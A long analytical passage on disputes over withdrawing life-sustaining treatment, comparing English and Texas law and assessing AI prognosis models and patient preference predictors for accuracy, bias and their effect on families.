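South Korea's Life-Sustaining Treatment Decisions Act (2016) gives the family a collective role when the patient left no documents. Two relatives can give matching accounts of what he wanted. If nobody knows, all his close relatives must agree to stop treatment. In either case, two doctors must first find that he is dying and that treatment can't reverse it. The man with pneumonia is stable, so his children couldn't authorise withdrawal even if they agreed. A patient who has no family and left no record of his wishes has nobody who could authorise it later.

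These differences matter when a hospital imports an AI tool. The Amsterdam model is based on the judgments of 36 doctors who can legally stop futile treatment without the family's consent. If it shows a doctor in Toronto that 66% of colleagues would withdraw treatment, that percentage reflects the judgments of doctors with a legal power she doesn't have.

Children need separate rules. Parents usually decide for a young child, but *Paediatric Preference Prediction* describes it as widely accepted that the child's best interests limit the parents' choice, and that parents can't normally choose something likely to cause serious harm. Children's views count for more as they mature, but courts have sometimes overridden a young person's refusal of life-sustaining treatment, even when the young person had capacity. In England, doctors can't use the Mental Capacity Act's general powers for anyone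 under 16, and nobody under 18 can make a binding advance refusal or appoint an attorney. A dispute over surgery for a newborn would go to the High Court.

### When English doctors call it a clinical decision

The main authority on English disputes is the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Townsend v Epsom and St Helier University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2026). The case concerned Robert Barnor, whose hospital stopped his dialysis against his family's wishes. A series of strokes had left him with severe brain damage. His doctors agreed that he would never regain consciousness, but his family said he followed them with his eyes and squeezed his wife's hand harder when asked.

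The hospital argued that its doctors had made a clinical decision not to offer more dialysis, so there was no treatment left for a court to consider. The first judge refused to let the daughter bring a case. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that every decision about an adult without capacity must be in his best interests, with "no carve out for 'clinical decisions'". If the family, the treating team and any second-opinion doctor agree to stop treatment, they don't need a judge. If they still disagree after discussion or mediation, the NHS body responsible must apply to the Court of Protection and pay for the case, and it can't avoid the hearing by withdrawing treatment first.

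The judgment doesn't mention AI, but it would presumably also stop a hospital doctor from citing an AI's 2% survival score, declaring the ventilator "not on offer" and treating that as final.

The court also confirmed that it can't make doctors give treatment they consider clinically inappropriate. If a judge found that dialysis was in Barnor's interests, no doctor would have to provide it, but the ruling could still help the family. Under the Act, a doctor's protection from liability depends on a reasonable belief that she is acting in the patient's best interests. A doctor who withdrew dialysis after such a ruling would have trouble claiming that protection. The ruling could also help the family find another hospital.

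The three outside opinions show how a second opinion can fail to reassure. An intensive care specialist examined Barnor and met his wife and daughter. A kidney specialist examined him but had no contact with the family. The third expert never saw him, and most of her report advised the hospital on procedure. According to the daughter, the family received none of the reports until February 11, the day of his last dialysis, though the hospital's records suggest they saw the first one earlier.

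The third expert's report did contain one useful suggestion, that a second doctor should say whether she would take over the patient and provide the treatment herself, because that would give the family a real alternative. The doctor of the man on the ventilator could add this to the open questions she already asks her colleague.

The law may soon change because the trust has appealed. The UK Supreme Court's *Townsend (Respondent) v Epsom and St Helier University Hospitals NHS Trust (Appellant)* (2026) lists a hearing for January 12 and 13, 2027. The daughter has cross-appealed because the Court of Appeal didn't order treatment in the meantime.

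Critics make the serious argument that a conscious patient can't force a doctor to offer dialysis, so it seems odd if an unconscious one can get a court hearing about it. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Is there space for clinical decision-making in relation to incapacitated adults?* points to an earlier Supreme Court ruling that people without capacity should get no less than others, but can't use the best interests test to demand more. *Clinical decisions versus best interests*, by Capsticks, the firm that acted for the trust, warns that more disputes will reach court.

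The reply is that a conscious patient can argue for himself and look for another doctor. Banerjee explains in *The Mental Capacity Act and clinical decisions*, a note for hospital staff, that if clinical judgment overrode the Act, the patient would lose the right to have a court decide whether the decision is lawful and in his best interests. That seems a good reason to allow a hearing when the decision is irreversible, even if the judge usually agrees with the doctors.

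### What doctors mean by futile

One of Barnor's outside experts wrote that putting him back on a ventilator would be futile because it "would not work to achieve the therapeutic goal of recovery", but the expert also thought it might stabilise him in the same or a worse state. Whether a treatment works therefore depends on its goal, and the doctors and the family may have different goals.

Prince and colleagues separate two meanings of futility. A treatment is *quantitatively* futile if the chance or size of the benefit is too small. To apply this definition, a doctor has to know the chance and decide how low is too low. A better model helps doctors estimate the chance but can't determine the cut-off. Any cut-off, whether 1% or 0.01%, is arbitrary, and a patient who will otherwise die may reasonably want to take a very small chance.

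A treatment is *qualitatively* futile if the quality of the life it preserves would be too poor. Prince and colleagues give the example of a bowel operation on someone who is permanently unconscious. Even if the operation succeeded, the patient would remain unconscious. A model might predict that outcome correctly, but someone must still decide whether the life is worth preserving, and by whose standard. In *Aintree v James* (2013), the UK Supreme Court asked whether treatment could restore a quality of life that the patient himself would regard as worthwhile.

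Rationing is a separate reason for stopping treatment. The treatment might benefit the patient, but someone else needs the bed more or the cost is too high. Doctors sometimes call treatment futile when the real reason is rationing, and a family told "nothing more can help him" can't challenge the actual decision.

Cost calculations also depend on value judgments. Suppose another month in intensive care costs £60,000 and gives the man a 12% chance of living three more years. Health economists count a year in full health as one quality-adjusted life year (QALY) and a year in poorer health as a fraction of one. If his years count as 0.6 each, the expected gain is 0.12 × 3 × 0.6 = 0.216 QALYs, at about £278,000 per QALY. If they count as 0.8, the cost falls to about £208,000 per QALY. The son and daughter disagree about how much his years should count, and the model can't supply that number.

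Prince and colleagues only sketch another possible index, which ranks patients by cost and by chance of success and multiplies the two ranks. Suppose one patient costs £20,000 to treat and has a 10% chance of success, while another costs £20,100 and has a 90% chance. The first ranks 1 on cost and 2 on chance, and the second ranks 2 and 1, so both score 2, even though an extra £100 buys nine times the chance. The example shows how a simple formula can hide a bad choice.

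### Whether AI could help to settle a dispute

Prince and colleagues argue that AI could still make these disputes rarer or easier to resolve. They propose several uses:

- **Sorting out the facts.** A system could take the patient's history, prognosis and goals and produce a table of where the two sides agree, where they differ and who has a fact wrong.
- **Improving the forecast.** More accurate predictions could correct a family's false hopes and also stop doctors from overstating how certain they are.
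- **Comparing a demand with public opinion.** A hospital could survey local people about treatment at the end of life and use a model to judge whether the family's position falls within reasonable disagreement.
- **Structuring a negotiation.** They point to *Family Winner*, a tool for divorce cases in which each side ranks what it cares about most.

The first proposal is the most promising because some disputes begin with a misunderstanding. A family may think "stable" means "getting better". A shared list of facts would help even if a nurse wrote it by hand, so researchers should compare the AI version with a handwritten one.

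Surveys of public opinion are better evidence of how a community wants to spend shared money than of whether a patient's demand is reasonable or what his life is worth to him. For example, if 4% of local people hold a religious belief that life must continue as long as possible, a model could class their view as an outlier, although most people would accept it as a sincere reason.

*Family Winner* also doesn't transfer easily to clinical disputes, because the decision to stop a ventilator can't be divided the way a divorcing couple can split their property so that each gets what matters most to them. Prince and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that such tools turn feelings into numbers, and cite a study suggesting they may suit only people with high emotional intelligence.

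They support using AI to assist people, provided that doctors or courts keep final responsibility, staff get training and legal protection, and workload doesn't increase much. The tool must also be accurate and tested locally, but that wouldn't be enough. If patients would rather have a relative decide, even knowing that the relative is more often wrong, respect for their autonomy might rule the tool out.

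Of the objections Prince and colleagues consider, opacity matters most in a dispute. Families often lose trust because they don't know the real reason for withdrawing treatment, and a model whose output can't be explained may make this worse. Prince and colleagues reply that doctors can't always explain their judgments either, and that greater accuracy may be worth some loss of transparency. This is a fair defence of using an opaque model to make a forecast, but it is less convincing when the family already distrusts the hospital, because they can't check that the model is accurate.

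Bias raises a related problem. When two groups recover at different rates, an imperfect model generally can't be equally well calibrated for both and also have the same false positive and false negative rates for both, so somebody has to choose which kind of fairness matters more. In a paper they describe as largely theoretical, Prince and colleagues suggest that AI may still be less biased than doctors' unaided judgments, but nobody has shown this for futility disputes.

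### When the doctor, the family and the model disagree

Suppose that a month later, a time-limited trial of treatment has failed, and the daughter now agrees with her brother that treatment should continue. The doctor, who would withdraw it, estimates that the man has a 3% chance of getting home with some daily help, but a model's estimate is 12%.

If the evidence behind the 12% is sound, she needs to find out whether the figure would change anyone's mind. She can ask herself whether she would continue if 12% were right, and ask the children whether they would stop if 3% were right.

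The answers depend on how each person compares two outcomes with stopping now. Let *B* be how much better recovery would be, and *H* how much worse it would be for him to die after weeks of further treatment. Continuing is worthwhile if the chance of recovery, *p*, satisfies

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, which is the same as *p* > *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*).

If the doctor thinks recovery is four times as good as a prolonged death is bad, her threshold for continuing is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. If the children think it is 99 times as good, theirs is 1%. All three could accept the 12% figure and still disrupt agreement on what to do, because it lies between their thresholds. It supports continuing if the ratio is above about 7.3 (0.88 ÷ 0.12). The decision should use the patient's ratio, which the outcome model has no information about.

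More time may settle the dispute, but less often than people hope. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients like him, 120 would recover. If 60% of those 120 and 10% of the other 880 show some improvement within a week, 160 patients will have improved. Of these, 72 (45%) will recover, so the doctor would now agree to continue. Of the 840 who don't improve, 48 (5.7%) will still recover. That chance is below the doctor's threshold but above the children's, so they would still disagree in 84% of cases. Another trial is more useful if the family can say beforehand what result would persuade them to stop.

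After that, the law determines the route.

| Step | England | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| More time | Treatment can continue while a court decides | Treatment must continue for at least 25 days after the committee's written decision |
| Second opinion | Usual before court | Optional before the committee meets |
| Mediation | Tried before court if discussion fails | Optional |
| Ethics committee | Can advise | Must review the case, and its agreement allows doctors to stop |
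| Transfer | Possible if another hospital would treat him | The hospital must help to look for one |
| Court | The NHS body applies, and a judge decides what is in his best interests | The family can ask for more time if a transfer looks likely |

In England, a judge would consider the 12%, along with everything his children know about him, as evidence about his best interests. The judge might well find it hard to call further treatment pointless. In Barnor's case, by contrast, the doctors were unanimous that he had no prospect of regaining consciousness. If the judge favoured continuing treatment and the doctor still refused, the hospital would have to look for another doctor willing to take over.

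In Texas, the decision could stay inside the hospital. The committee might agree with the doctor that treatment is inappropriate, since the statute doesn't set a percentage. The children would then have at least 25 days to find another hospital. That wait would also be a further trial, and a clear improvement might change the doctor's mind.

Prince and colleagues expect the model's influence to depend on the institution. A hospital that prioritizes medical opinion might give the AI's forecast the most weight if the model has a better record than its doctors, while one that prioritizes patients' preferences might give it little weight. They concede that a third opinion could complicate some disputes, but hope it will resolve others.

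In this case, the model's output supports the family's position more than the doctor's. A hospital that cites the model when it predicts death but dismisses it when it predicts recovery will deservedly lose the family's trust. The hospital should decide how much weight to give the output before it knows which side the output will support.

### How well ethics committees perform

The best-known trial of ethics consultation predates these AI tools. In *Effect of Ethics Consultations on Nonbeneficial Life-Sustaining Treatments in the Intensive Care Setting*, Schneiderman and colleagues (2003) randomly assigned 551 intensive care patients in seven American hospitals to an offer of ethics consultation or to usual care. Each patient's treatment involved a conflict over values. Death rates were similar. Among patients who died in hospital, those in the consultation group spent about three fewer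 days there and nearly two fewer on a ventilator. Most of the staff and relatives who took part found the consultation helpful.

A shorter stay before death is good if the extra days would only have brought suffering. But the trial couldn't show whether each decision was right, and 551 patients are too few to rule out a small number of wrongful withdrawals of treatment. The trial also tested consultation, in which someone helps the parties talk, so it provides little evidence about a committee with the power to overrule a family.

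Marshall and colleagues suggest hospital policies on treatment that may be futile and ethics consultation for conflicts, but rate the evidence for both as low-certainty. According to Prince and colleagues, the American Medical Association recommends a five-step process for resolving disputes, followed if necessary by an ethics committee, a transfer and finally an end to treatment.

Critics cited by Prince and colleagues say that a committee often just passes the decision from one set of doctors to another, that nobody outside the hospital reviews the result, and that committees lack clear criteria. AI could make the first problem worse. If every member reads the same prediction before the meeting, the committee may repeat the treating doctor's mistake and make it look like a consensus.

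A hospital could reduce that risk by appointing some committee members who aren't doctors, hearing from the family directly and asking one member to argue for continued treatment. Members could also write down their views before they see the AI output, as the treating doctor did. Nobody appears to have tested whether these measures change committees' decisions.

A court is more independent, but people often object that it is too slow. In Barnor's case, the first judge heard the daughter's application four days after she made it, and most of the delay came before she applied. The hospital had all three outside reports by late November 2025, and his long-term dialysis line didn't fail until January 30. If the hospital had shared the reports and applied to the court in November, a judge would have had ten weeks to decide while he could still receive dialysis.

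## Predicting what the patient would have wanted

Whoever makes the final decision about the man on the ventilator will want to know what he would have chosen, and his children disagree about that. A patient preference predictor would estimate his choice from surveys of other people or from his own emails and messages. Researchers want to build one mainly because families are often wrong about what a patient would want.

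### How well families know a patient's wishes

A commonly cited systematic review from 2006 found that surrogates were wrong about 32% of the time when predicting what patients would choose in hypothetical cases. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) add that surrogates often assumed the patient shared their own preferences. Doctors may predict even less accurately, so leaving the prediction to the medical team wouldn't solve the problem.

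Meier and colleagues also measured how well Swiss couples know each other's wishes. They used the answers of 667 people aged 50 or over, whose partners had completed the same questionnaire in 2019 or 2020.

| What the questionnaire asked about | Wanted it for themselves | Wrong about their partner |
|---|---|---|
| Resuscitation if the heart or breathing stopped, in their current health | 63.3% | 27.3% |
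| No life-prolonging treatment if they were unlikely to regain capacity | 94.6% | 8.4% |
| Reduced awareness to relieve unbearable symptoms | 59.1% | 30.4% |

People could also answer that they had no idea, so not everyone who avoided a wrong answer was right about their partner. On life-prolonging treatment, 81.3% were right, and about 10% must have said they didn't know. People got an average of 1.9 of the three answers right, so across the questions on resuscitation and reduced awareness, they must have been right only a little over half the time.

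Yet more than 80% thought they knew their partner's treatment wishes "rather" or "very" well. These people scored about half a point higher out of three than those who felt unsure, so a surrogate's confidence is some evidence of accuracy. Discussing treatment wishes beforehand helps less than one would hope. In some of the research that Meier and colleagues cite, it reduced the number of surrogates who said they didn't know without making their predictions more accurate, though other studies found a benefit.

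All of this comes from questionnaires. The man's daughter has sat beside his bed for three weeks. That might make her a better judge of his wishes or only more afraid of losing him, and nobody can tell which, because he can't be asked what he wants.

The task is also hard on families. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* cites research in which surrogates described stress, guilt and doubt about whether they had decided correctly. According to Meier and colleagues, surrogates suffer more distress when they know little about what the patient wanted. A tool that gave them reliable information might therefore help them as well as the patient.

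### How firm those wishes are

A prediction can also fail because the patient's wishes changed. More than a third of seriously ill outpatients in the study described earlier changed their minds about resuscitation or ventilation within a year. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (Ahmad, 2025) describes a "frozen self" error, in which a system presents someone's old values as current, and suggests dating every recorded wish and updating it as the illness progresses.

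Wishes also depend on what people believe about a treatment. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, asked older Swiss adults how likely a 70-year-old was to leave hospital alive after resuscitation outside a hospital. Only 9.3% judged the chance correctly, and 65.2% wanted resuscitation for themselves. Those who overestimated survival were more likely to want it. In a test of a planning tool, *PreCare* (2025), one user decided to refuse all treatments after learning that resuscitation fails more often than it succeeds. The user said they would probably have accepted them all without that information.

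This is only one case, but it points to a problem with training a model on surveys. The model learns what people say they want, even when they are mistaken about what the treatment can do. Substituted judgment means deciding as the man would in his present situation, presumably after someone had explained it to him properly. A model could predict his questionnaire answer perfectly and still be wrong about that decision.

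### How the predictors would work

Rid and Wendler's survey for the population predictor would ask people about their health, general attitudes and relevant experiences, as well as traits such as age and religion. A statistical model would then estimate how these characteristics relate to the treatments people say they would accept. When a patient loses capacity, staff would enter the patient's characteristics and get the probability that the patient would accept each treatment.

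If a well-calibrated model estimates a 70% chance that a patient would refuse long-term ventilation, about three in ten patients with the same estimate would accept it, and the model's output doesn't show whether this patient is one of them.

Rid and Wendler described three ways to use a prediction of the patient's wishes: as an aid to discussion, as a weak default that applies unless the surrogate objects, or as a strong default that gives way only to a compelling reason. The strong default would greatly change the family's position, because a son who disagreed with the prediction, for example, would have to prove that his father was unlike other men of his age and background.

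The personalised version, which Earp and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses a language model. Developers first train the model to predict the next word or piece of a word in a large body of general text. They then fine-tune it by training it further on the patient's own emails, posts and messages, and perhaps on his medical records or a recorded interview. Staff would describe the medical situation and ask the model what the patient would choose. The output is text, so it can include reasons as well as an answer.

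In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answer their critics and say they haven't yet finished or formally tested a detailed prototype of their prediction tool. They also clarify that the tool should predict which treatment fits a patient's deeper values, even if he would have chosen otherwise. For example, if a morbid fear of needles had always stopped him from accepting injections, the tool shouldn't recommend refusing them now that he is unconscious.

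This is sensible, but it makes the tool harder to test. Researchers usually check a predictor against the choices people state, so they would score a model as wrong if it correctly discounted the fear of needles. Before testing it, someone would have to decide which of a person's choices express his values and which are lapses.

### What the tests show

Starke, Schopp and colleagues built the first working predictor based on machine learning (*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, 2025). They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans to predict whether each person would want resuscitation. One model used only demographic data, another used information a hospital would probably have on record, and a third added more about the person's preferences. None of the three was a language model trained on a person's writings.

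The researchers split the participants into five groups and tested each model on every group after training it on the other four. The best average accuracy was 70.6%. All three models predicted better than the participants' partners did.

The comparison with partners is encouraging, but the models can also be compared with a simple rule that predicts "yes" for everybody. In the two other analyses of Swiss survey data, 63.3% and 65.2% of people wanted resuscitation. If Starke and colleagues' participants answered similarly, this rule would be right nearly two-thirds of the time, and the best model would improve on it by only five to seven percentage points. The rule might well beat many partners too. The partners' "don't know" answers also affect the comparison, because a partner may honestly decline to make a prediction, which a model never does.

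Accuracy also doesn't show the direction of the errors. Ahmad points out that wrongly predicting that someone would refuse resuscitation is worse than the opposite mistake, because doctors and family can still review a decision to treat. The table below assumes that 650 of 1,000 people want resuscitation. Its second row describes a hypothetical model with the same 70.6% accuracy but an invented split between the two kinds of error.

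| | Right | Wrongly predicted to refuse | Wrongly predicted to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict "yes" for everyone | 650 | 0 | 350 |
| Model with 70.6% accuracy | 706 | 100 | 194 |

The model gets 56 more people right than the crude rule. If doctors follow it, there will be 156 fewer unwanted resuscitations, but 100 people who wanted resuscitation won't receive it. The crude rule therefore does less harm if a wrong refusal is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a wrong resuscitation (156 ÷ 100). Ahmad suggests training models to penalise wrong refusals more heavily, but developers would have to make a value judgment about how much more heavily.

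A result on resuscitation also does not carry over to the man's ventilator. The Swiss questionnaire asked people about having a cardiac arrest in their current state of health, but he has already spent three weeks in intensive care. *Older adults’ medical preferences for the end of life*, based on the same survey programme, acknowledges that people in very poor health or in nursing homes may be under-represented. The question about life-prolonging treatment looks closer to his case, but it described someone unlikely to regain capacity, and he may well regain it. A model could also reach about 95% accuracy on that question by predicting "no treatment" for everyone.

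Tests of language models are smaller and measure different things:

- **Following written values.** Nolan and colleagues' 2024 study used 50 simulated patients, each with five value profiles in different formats. Three experts rated the model's recommendations. Nolan and colleagues report average scores of 3.92 out of 5 for medical plausibility and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's values. Short free-text descriptions of those values worked best. The model had the values in front of it, so the study didn't test whether it could work them out.
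- **Learning from the person.** Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, had 15 people train a GPT-4o agent to act as their proxy in five resuscitation scenarios. The participants agreed with 86.7% of its decisions, equivalent to 65 of 75. But they were awake, had just told the system what they valued and could see what it decided, so some may have gone along with it.
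- **Using people's reasons.** In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), researchers predicted how people would prioritise donor hearts. Language models that had people's written explanations did no better than a simple linear model without them. Sharing out hearts is a different decision, but the result is a warning against assuming that richer text brings better predictions.

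Earp and colleagues also cite a study of 1,052 people who each gave a two-hour interview. Researchers gave the interviews to language models, which then answered a general social survey in each person's place. The models matched people's answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues write that something like 85% accuracy on medical choices would be much better than most surrogates manage. But the study's 85% is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers. If they repeated 80% of them, the models were right about 68% of the time, the same as the surrogates in the 2006 review. Marchegiani adds that the researchers put the interviews directly into the model's instructions and did no fine-tuning, so the study is weak evidence of how well a model trained on years of old emails would do.

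Ahmad, who is working towards the Harborview pilot, told Ars Technica in October 2025 that he had spent most of the year in the "conceptual phase". His models use injury severity, medical history, earlier treatment choices and demographic data. He eventually aims to predict patients' preferences correctly about two-thirds of the time. That would roughly match the surrogates' accuracy in the 2006 review, but on resuscitation it would be barely more accurate than predicting "yes" for everyone in the Swiss surveys.

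Researchers can check a prediction of what a patient would have wanted only if the patient survives and later tells them. If a model predicts that a patient would refuse treatment, and the patient dies after doctors stop it, no one can contradict the prediction. If the model wrongly predicts that a patient would accept treatment, the patient may recover and say so. As with wrong predictions of death, researchers are therefore least likely to find the more dangerous mistake, which is wrongly predicting refusal. Even a survivor's answer is imperfect evidence, because the illness may have changed the patient's mind.

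Earp and colleagues propose asking healthy people what they would want in hypothetical cases, then comparing how well a model and their relatives predict their answers. Researchers could also include patients who are close to losing capacity, recording their wishes shortly beforehand and, if they recover, asking them again. This seems the best available test, and it should include patients who face weeks of ventilation.

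### When the family and the model disagree

Suppose a hospital had a model that was right 70.6% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and surrogates who were right 68% of the time. If their errors were independent, 1,000 decisions would divide like this:

| | Surrogate right | Surrogate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 480 | 226 |
| **Model wrong** | 200 | 94 |

The model and the surrogate agree in 574 of 1,000 cases, and they are right in 480 of those (84%). In the 426 cases where they disagree, the model is right in 226 (53%). That is close to chance, so the prediction is a poor reason to overrule a surrogate. A hospital that always followed the model would get 26 more decisions right per 1,000 than one that always followed the surrogate.

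The man's daughter and son, his two surrogates, give his doctor contradictory answers. If they are equally reliable and their errors are independent, their answers cancel out, and the child whose answer matches the model's prediction is right 70.6% of the time. The model therefore looks most useful when the surrogates are tied. It would still be wrong in almost three cases out of ten, and one child may know their father much better than the other.

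The family's and the model's errors are unlikely to be independent, because a patient with unusual wishes is hard for anyone to predict. If most people want resuscitation, both will tend to be wrong about someone who doesn't. The invented model above was right about 85% of the people who wanted resuscitation and 45% of those who didn't. If surrogates were right about 80% and 46% respectively, their overall accuracy would still be 68%. But even with no other link between their errors, the model and the surrogates would be right in only about 80% of the cases where they agreed, rather than the 84% expected if their errors were independent.

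The daughter's opinion and the model's prediction could be linked in other ways. The model may have learned from emails that she also read, or staff may have entered answers that she supplied. If she sees the prediction before giving her own opinion, her agreement may add no evidence. There is also reason to expect some independence, because relatives tend to project their own wishes onto the patient, while a population model treats him as typical of his group. Nobody has measured how far these effects offset each other.

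### Whether a prediction respects the patient

The oldest objection to the population predictor is that it uses the wrong kind of evidence. Two men of the same age, religion and education may want opposite things for good reasons, and a decision based on those characteristics ignores the reasons. On this view, even an accurate prediction fails to respect the patient's autonomy.

Earp and colleagues designed the personalised version partly to answer this objection, by using evidence about the individual patient. They also doubt that a surrogate must always understand the patient's reasons. Knowing that a patient would refuse treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery is helpful even if nobody can explain why. This argument is persuasive when the evidence is something the patient said, but less so when it is a statistical guess, because without the patient's reasons nobody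 can tell whether they apply to an unforeseen situation.

Another reply is that many people would want others to use a predictor for them. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% would want one if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% would not. In another study, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates were in favour. If the man had agreed to it in advance, using a predictor would respect his wishes about how others should decide for him. But some people object, so a hospital can't assume consent. The respondents were also judging an idea, not a tool with a known error rate.

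*AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids the objection by proposing predictors for best interests decisions. When nobody knows what a patient valued, the people deciding must already rely on impersonal information. Better data about what similar people want might make those decisions faster and more consistent. This use is reasonable for a patient with no known family or friends, though what most people choose in a survey isn't necessarily best for that patient. It is less suitable for the man, because his children know a good deal about him.

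Even supporters of preference predictors rank a patient's stated wishes above a predicted preference. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* gives two reasons: a statement is direct evidence of what someone wanted, and an advance directive is also an act of deciding, which a prediction can never be. The paper therefore urges developers to put at least as much effort into helping people record their wishes as into predicting them.

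Earp and colleagues reply that health services have promoted advance planning for decades with limited uptake. They cite a review that found no evidence that such planning influences decisions at the end of life or makes care more likely to match patients' goals. They also like the suggestion of combining the approaches by having a model draft an advance directive, which the person corrects while still able to. That is probably the best use of the technology, because the one person who knows the answer can catch the mistakes. It comes too late for the man, but it could help his children write their own directives.

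### Finding what the patient said

Marchegiani argues that the personalised predictor is either unnecessary or unhelpful. If the man's messages show what he would have wanted, his family and doctors should read them. Fine-tuning mixes them into the model and loses the date, the recipient and any sign of whether he was joking. If his messages don't show what he would have wanted, the model still produces an answer, filling the gap with patterns from its general training. The answer may sound like him, and his family would be unlikely to realise that it rests on other people's views.

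One proposed alternative to predicting a patient's wishes is a search tool, the patient preference retriever. It would convert passages from the patient's digital records into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then find the passages closest in meaning to the medical question. It would show the patient's own words, unchanged, with their date, source and context, sorted into statements for and against the treatment. The patient's relatives and doctors would decide what the statements meant.

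Suppose the search finds a message from 2019 in which the man told a friend, "If I end up like Dad, switch me off." A fine-tuned model might predict from this, with high confidence, that he would refuse treatment. A doctor who reads the message itself can ask his children what happened to their grandfather. If the grandfather had advanced dementia and recognised nobody, the message is little evidence of whether the man would accept living with slight breathlessness and help with dressing.

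Earp and colleagues had already answered a similar worry, that models would rely on their general training rather than the patient's data. They regard this as a technical problem because developers can choose how strongly the patient's data influences the model. They want to build the tool and test it. They also suggest the tool could cite evidence for its answer, such as an email in which the patient said he would never want to live unable to communicate. But language models can invent such evidence, so someone would have to find the email, which would itself make the prediction largely unnecessary.

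The dilemma leaves out the possibility that the evidence consists of many weak clues. Suppose the doctor thinks refusal and acceptance equally likely before reading the patient's messages, then finds five remarks, each 1.5 times as likely to come from someone who would refuse. If the remarks are independent, the odds of refusal rise to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. No single remark would settle the question, and a good model might combine them better than a tired relative would. But one person's remarks are seldom independent, and no one has shown that fine-tuning teaches a model to weigh such clues correctly.

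For now the retriever is safer, since anyone can check a quotation against the original. It could still mislead by missing an important message or listing an angry one first. It also needs access to private correspondence. Earp and colleagues would ask people's permission in advance where possible, let them exclude sources such as social media, and run the model on local computers so that the data needn't leave the hospital. Where advance permission isn't possible, they would rely on proxy consent, so the man's children might read things he never meant them to see.

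### Whose wishes the data contain

Medical records reflect what staff asked and wrote down, and Ahmad warns that they often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients. In American studies he cites, Black and Hispanic patients were less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders. Mistrust of hospitals and cultural differences both contribute to this gap, and a model trained on these records would learn the gap but not the reasons for it.

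Forcing the model to predict refusal equally often in every group wouldn't solve the problem, because it could hide real differences in what people want. Ahmad expects a model built on one patient's own data to do much better. That seems right for patients who have written a lot about their lives. A patient who rarely writes, or writes in a language the model handles badly, would get a prediction based mostly on other people's data. The hospital should therefore ask for error rates for each group, with wrong predictions of refusal counted separately.

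Healthy people can also misjudge life with a disability, and nearly everyone in the data may share this blind spot. Brendel mentioned people who report a better quality of life a year after a devastating injury. The man was healthy enough to live independently when he told his daughter he would hate to depend on anyone. A model trained on healthy people's answers, or on messages he wrote before his illness, could reproduce that fear as a prediction that he would refuse treatment.

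A related criticism is that patients predict their own future preferences badly. Earp and colleagues reply that surrogates have the same problem, and that the criticism, taken to an extreme, would also invalidate advance directives. They are right that no method avoids the problem. But unlike a prediction, a directive has the authority of the person who wrote it, even if that person misjudged the future. If a patient is predicted to refuse treatment because of an expected disability, the doctor should find out how the patient coped with earlier losses and whether he or she knew anyone who lived with such a disability.

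### Pressure on the family

A frightened relative may find it hard to argue with a prediction given as a percentage. Critics cited by Earp and colleagues fear that surrogates will feel they have to disprove the model, or that doctors will use it to sideline surrogates. Predictors also leave out the setting, the timing and the patient's relationships. *Patient preference predictors revisited* treats this fault as a design problem.

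Earp and colleagues reply that families should be free to ignore the prediction unless the patient is known to have wanted it used. They add that people must remain responsible for the decision. They think disagreement could be useful, because a son who has to explain why the model is wrong might realise he is describing his own wishes, or remember a conversation that changes everyone's mind. Families already have to give reasons when they disagree with doctors, so the burden isn't entirely new.

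Demanding more proof from the surrogate than from the model would be fairer if the model were much more accurate. When a model that is 70.6% accurate disagrees with a surrogate who is 68% accurate, the 53% figure doesn't justify that demand. The choice to ignore the prediction also means little if the doctor has already seen it and it has changed how she talks to the family.

Earp and colleagues hope that a predictor would ease the burden on surrogates, because the decision would no longer seem to rest on them alone. That could happen, particularly if the prediction matched what the surrogates already believed. But a daughter who overruled the prediction might wonder for years whether she had betrayed her father. Researchers would have to follow families after the patient's death to find out which outcome is more common.

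### Before anyone shows a prediction

The man's doctor can improve on the usual question, "What would he have wanted?", without any software. The questions below are based on the errors described above, but nobody has tested them as a set. She should ask the daughter and the son separately, and write down their answers before either sees a prediction.

1. *What did he say, when, and what was happening at the time?* She records his words as closely as possible and keeps them apart from what his children infer.
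2. *How did he deal with illness or needing help in the past?* A man who hated the idea of a walking stick and then used one happily for years has shown something that a questionnaire wouldn't.
3. *What do you think he would choose now, and how sure are you?* She describes his likely recovery first, and makes it clear that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer.
4. *What would you choose for yourself?* If the answer is the same, that doesn't make it wrong, but she can ask what in his life supports it.
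5. *Would he have wanted anyone to use a computer prediction, or to search his messages?* If he would have objected, she does neither.

The clinician shouldn't show the family a prediction if the patient can communicate a choice, or if he left a directive or a clear statement that covers the situation. She also shouldn't show it if the developers tested the model on a different question, such as resuscitation when the decision is about a ventilator, or if they can't say how much better it does than predicting the most common answer for everyone. If the family doesn't want to see the prediction, she shouldn't show it to them or look at it herself.

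The temptation to rely on a prediction is strongest when a patient has no surrogate, and nobody is there to say that it doesn't sound like him. Whoever has the legal power to decide might then treat the prediction as one piece of evidence, along with anything that neighbours, carers or the patient's family doctor remember. If it suggests that he would have wanted treatment, that is a good reason to hesitate before withdrawing it. But a predicted refusal shouldn't be the reason for withdrawal, because at today's accuracy too many patients predicted to refuse treatment would have wanted to live.

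No published test comes close to meeting these conditions for this man. If the screen shows "70% likely to refuse long-term ventilation", his doctor should leave the prediction out of the family meeting and use the time to find out what he meant when he said he would hate to depend on anyone.

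## Talking with the family and obtaining consent

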